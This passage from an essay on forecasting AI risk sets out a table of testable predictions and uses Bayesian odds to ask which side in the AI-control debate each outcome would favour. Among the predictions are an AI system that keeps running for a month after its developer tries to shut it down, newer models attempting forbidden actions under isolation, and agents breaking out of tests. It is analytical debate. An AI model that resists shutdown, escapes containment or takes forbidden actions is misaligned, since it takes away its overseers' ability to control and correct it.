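| An AI company would choose AI over its best human research team | End of 2027 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead | People who expect slow progress |
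| An AI system keeps running for a month after its developer tries to shut it down | End of 2027 | Coxon | Barnett and colleagues |
| Under equally strict isolation, newer models attempt forbidden actions more often per thousand tasks | End of 2028 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |

The first two questions are about capability, and the outcome could still be good if the answer to both is "yes". The last two are about control, which is where Hubinger is fearful and Barnett and his colleagues are optimistic.

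Suppose the worried side gives the last prediction a 60% chance and the optimists give it 20%. The odds that the worried side is right would triple if the prediction came true and halve if it failed (0.4/0.8). By the earlier calculation, it would take about 66 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds of a 10% forecast against one of 0.1%.

Both sides would have to agree on the wording beforehand. Recht cites the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who thinks that opponents with different values will always find something new to dispute in the latest data. Coxon's phrase "out of control" is vague enough to allow such a dispute. At the end of 2027, he could cite agents that broke out of a test, and his critics could reply that the developers switched those agents off.
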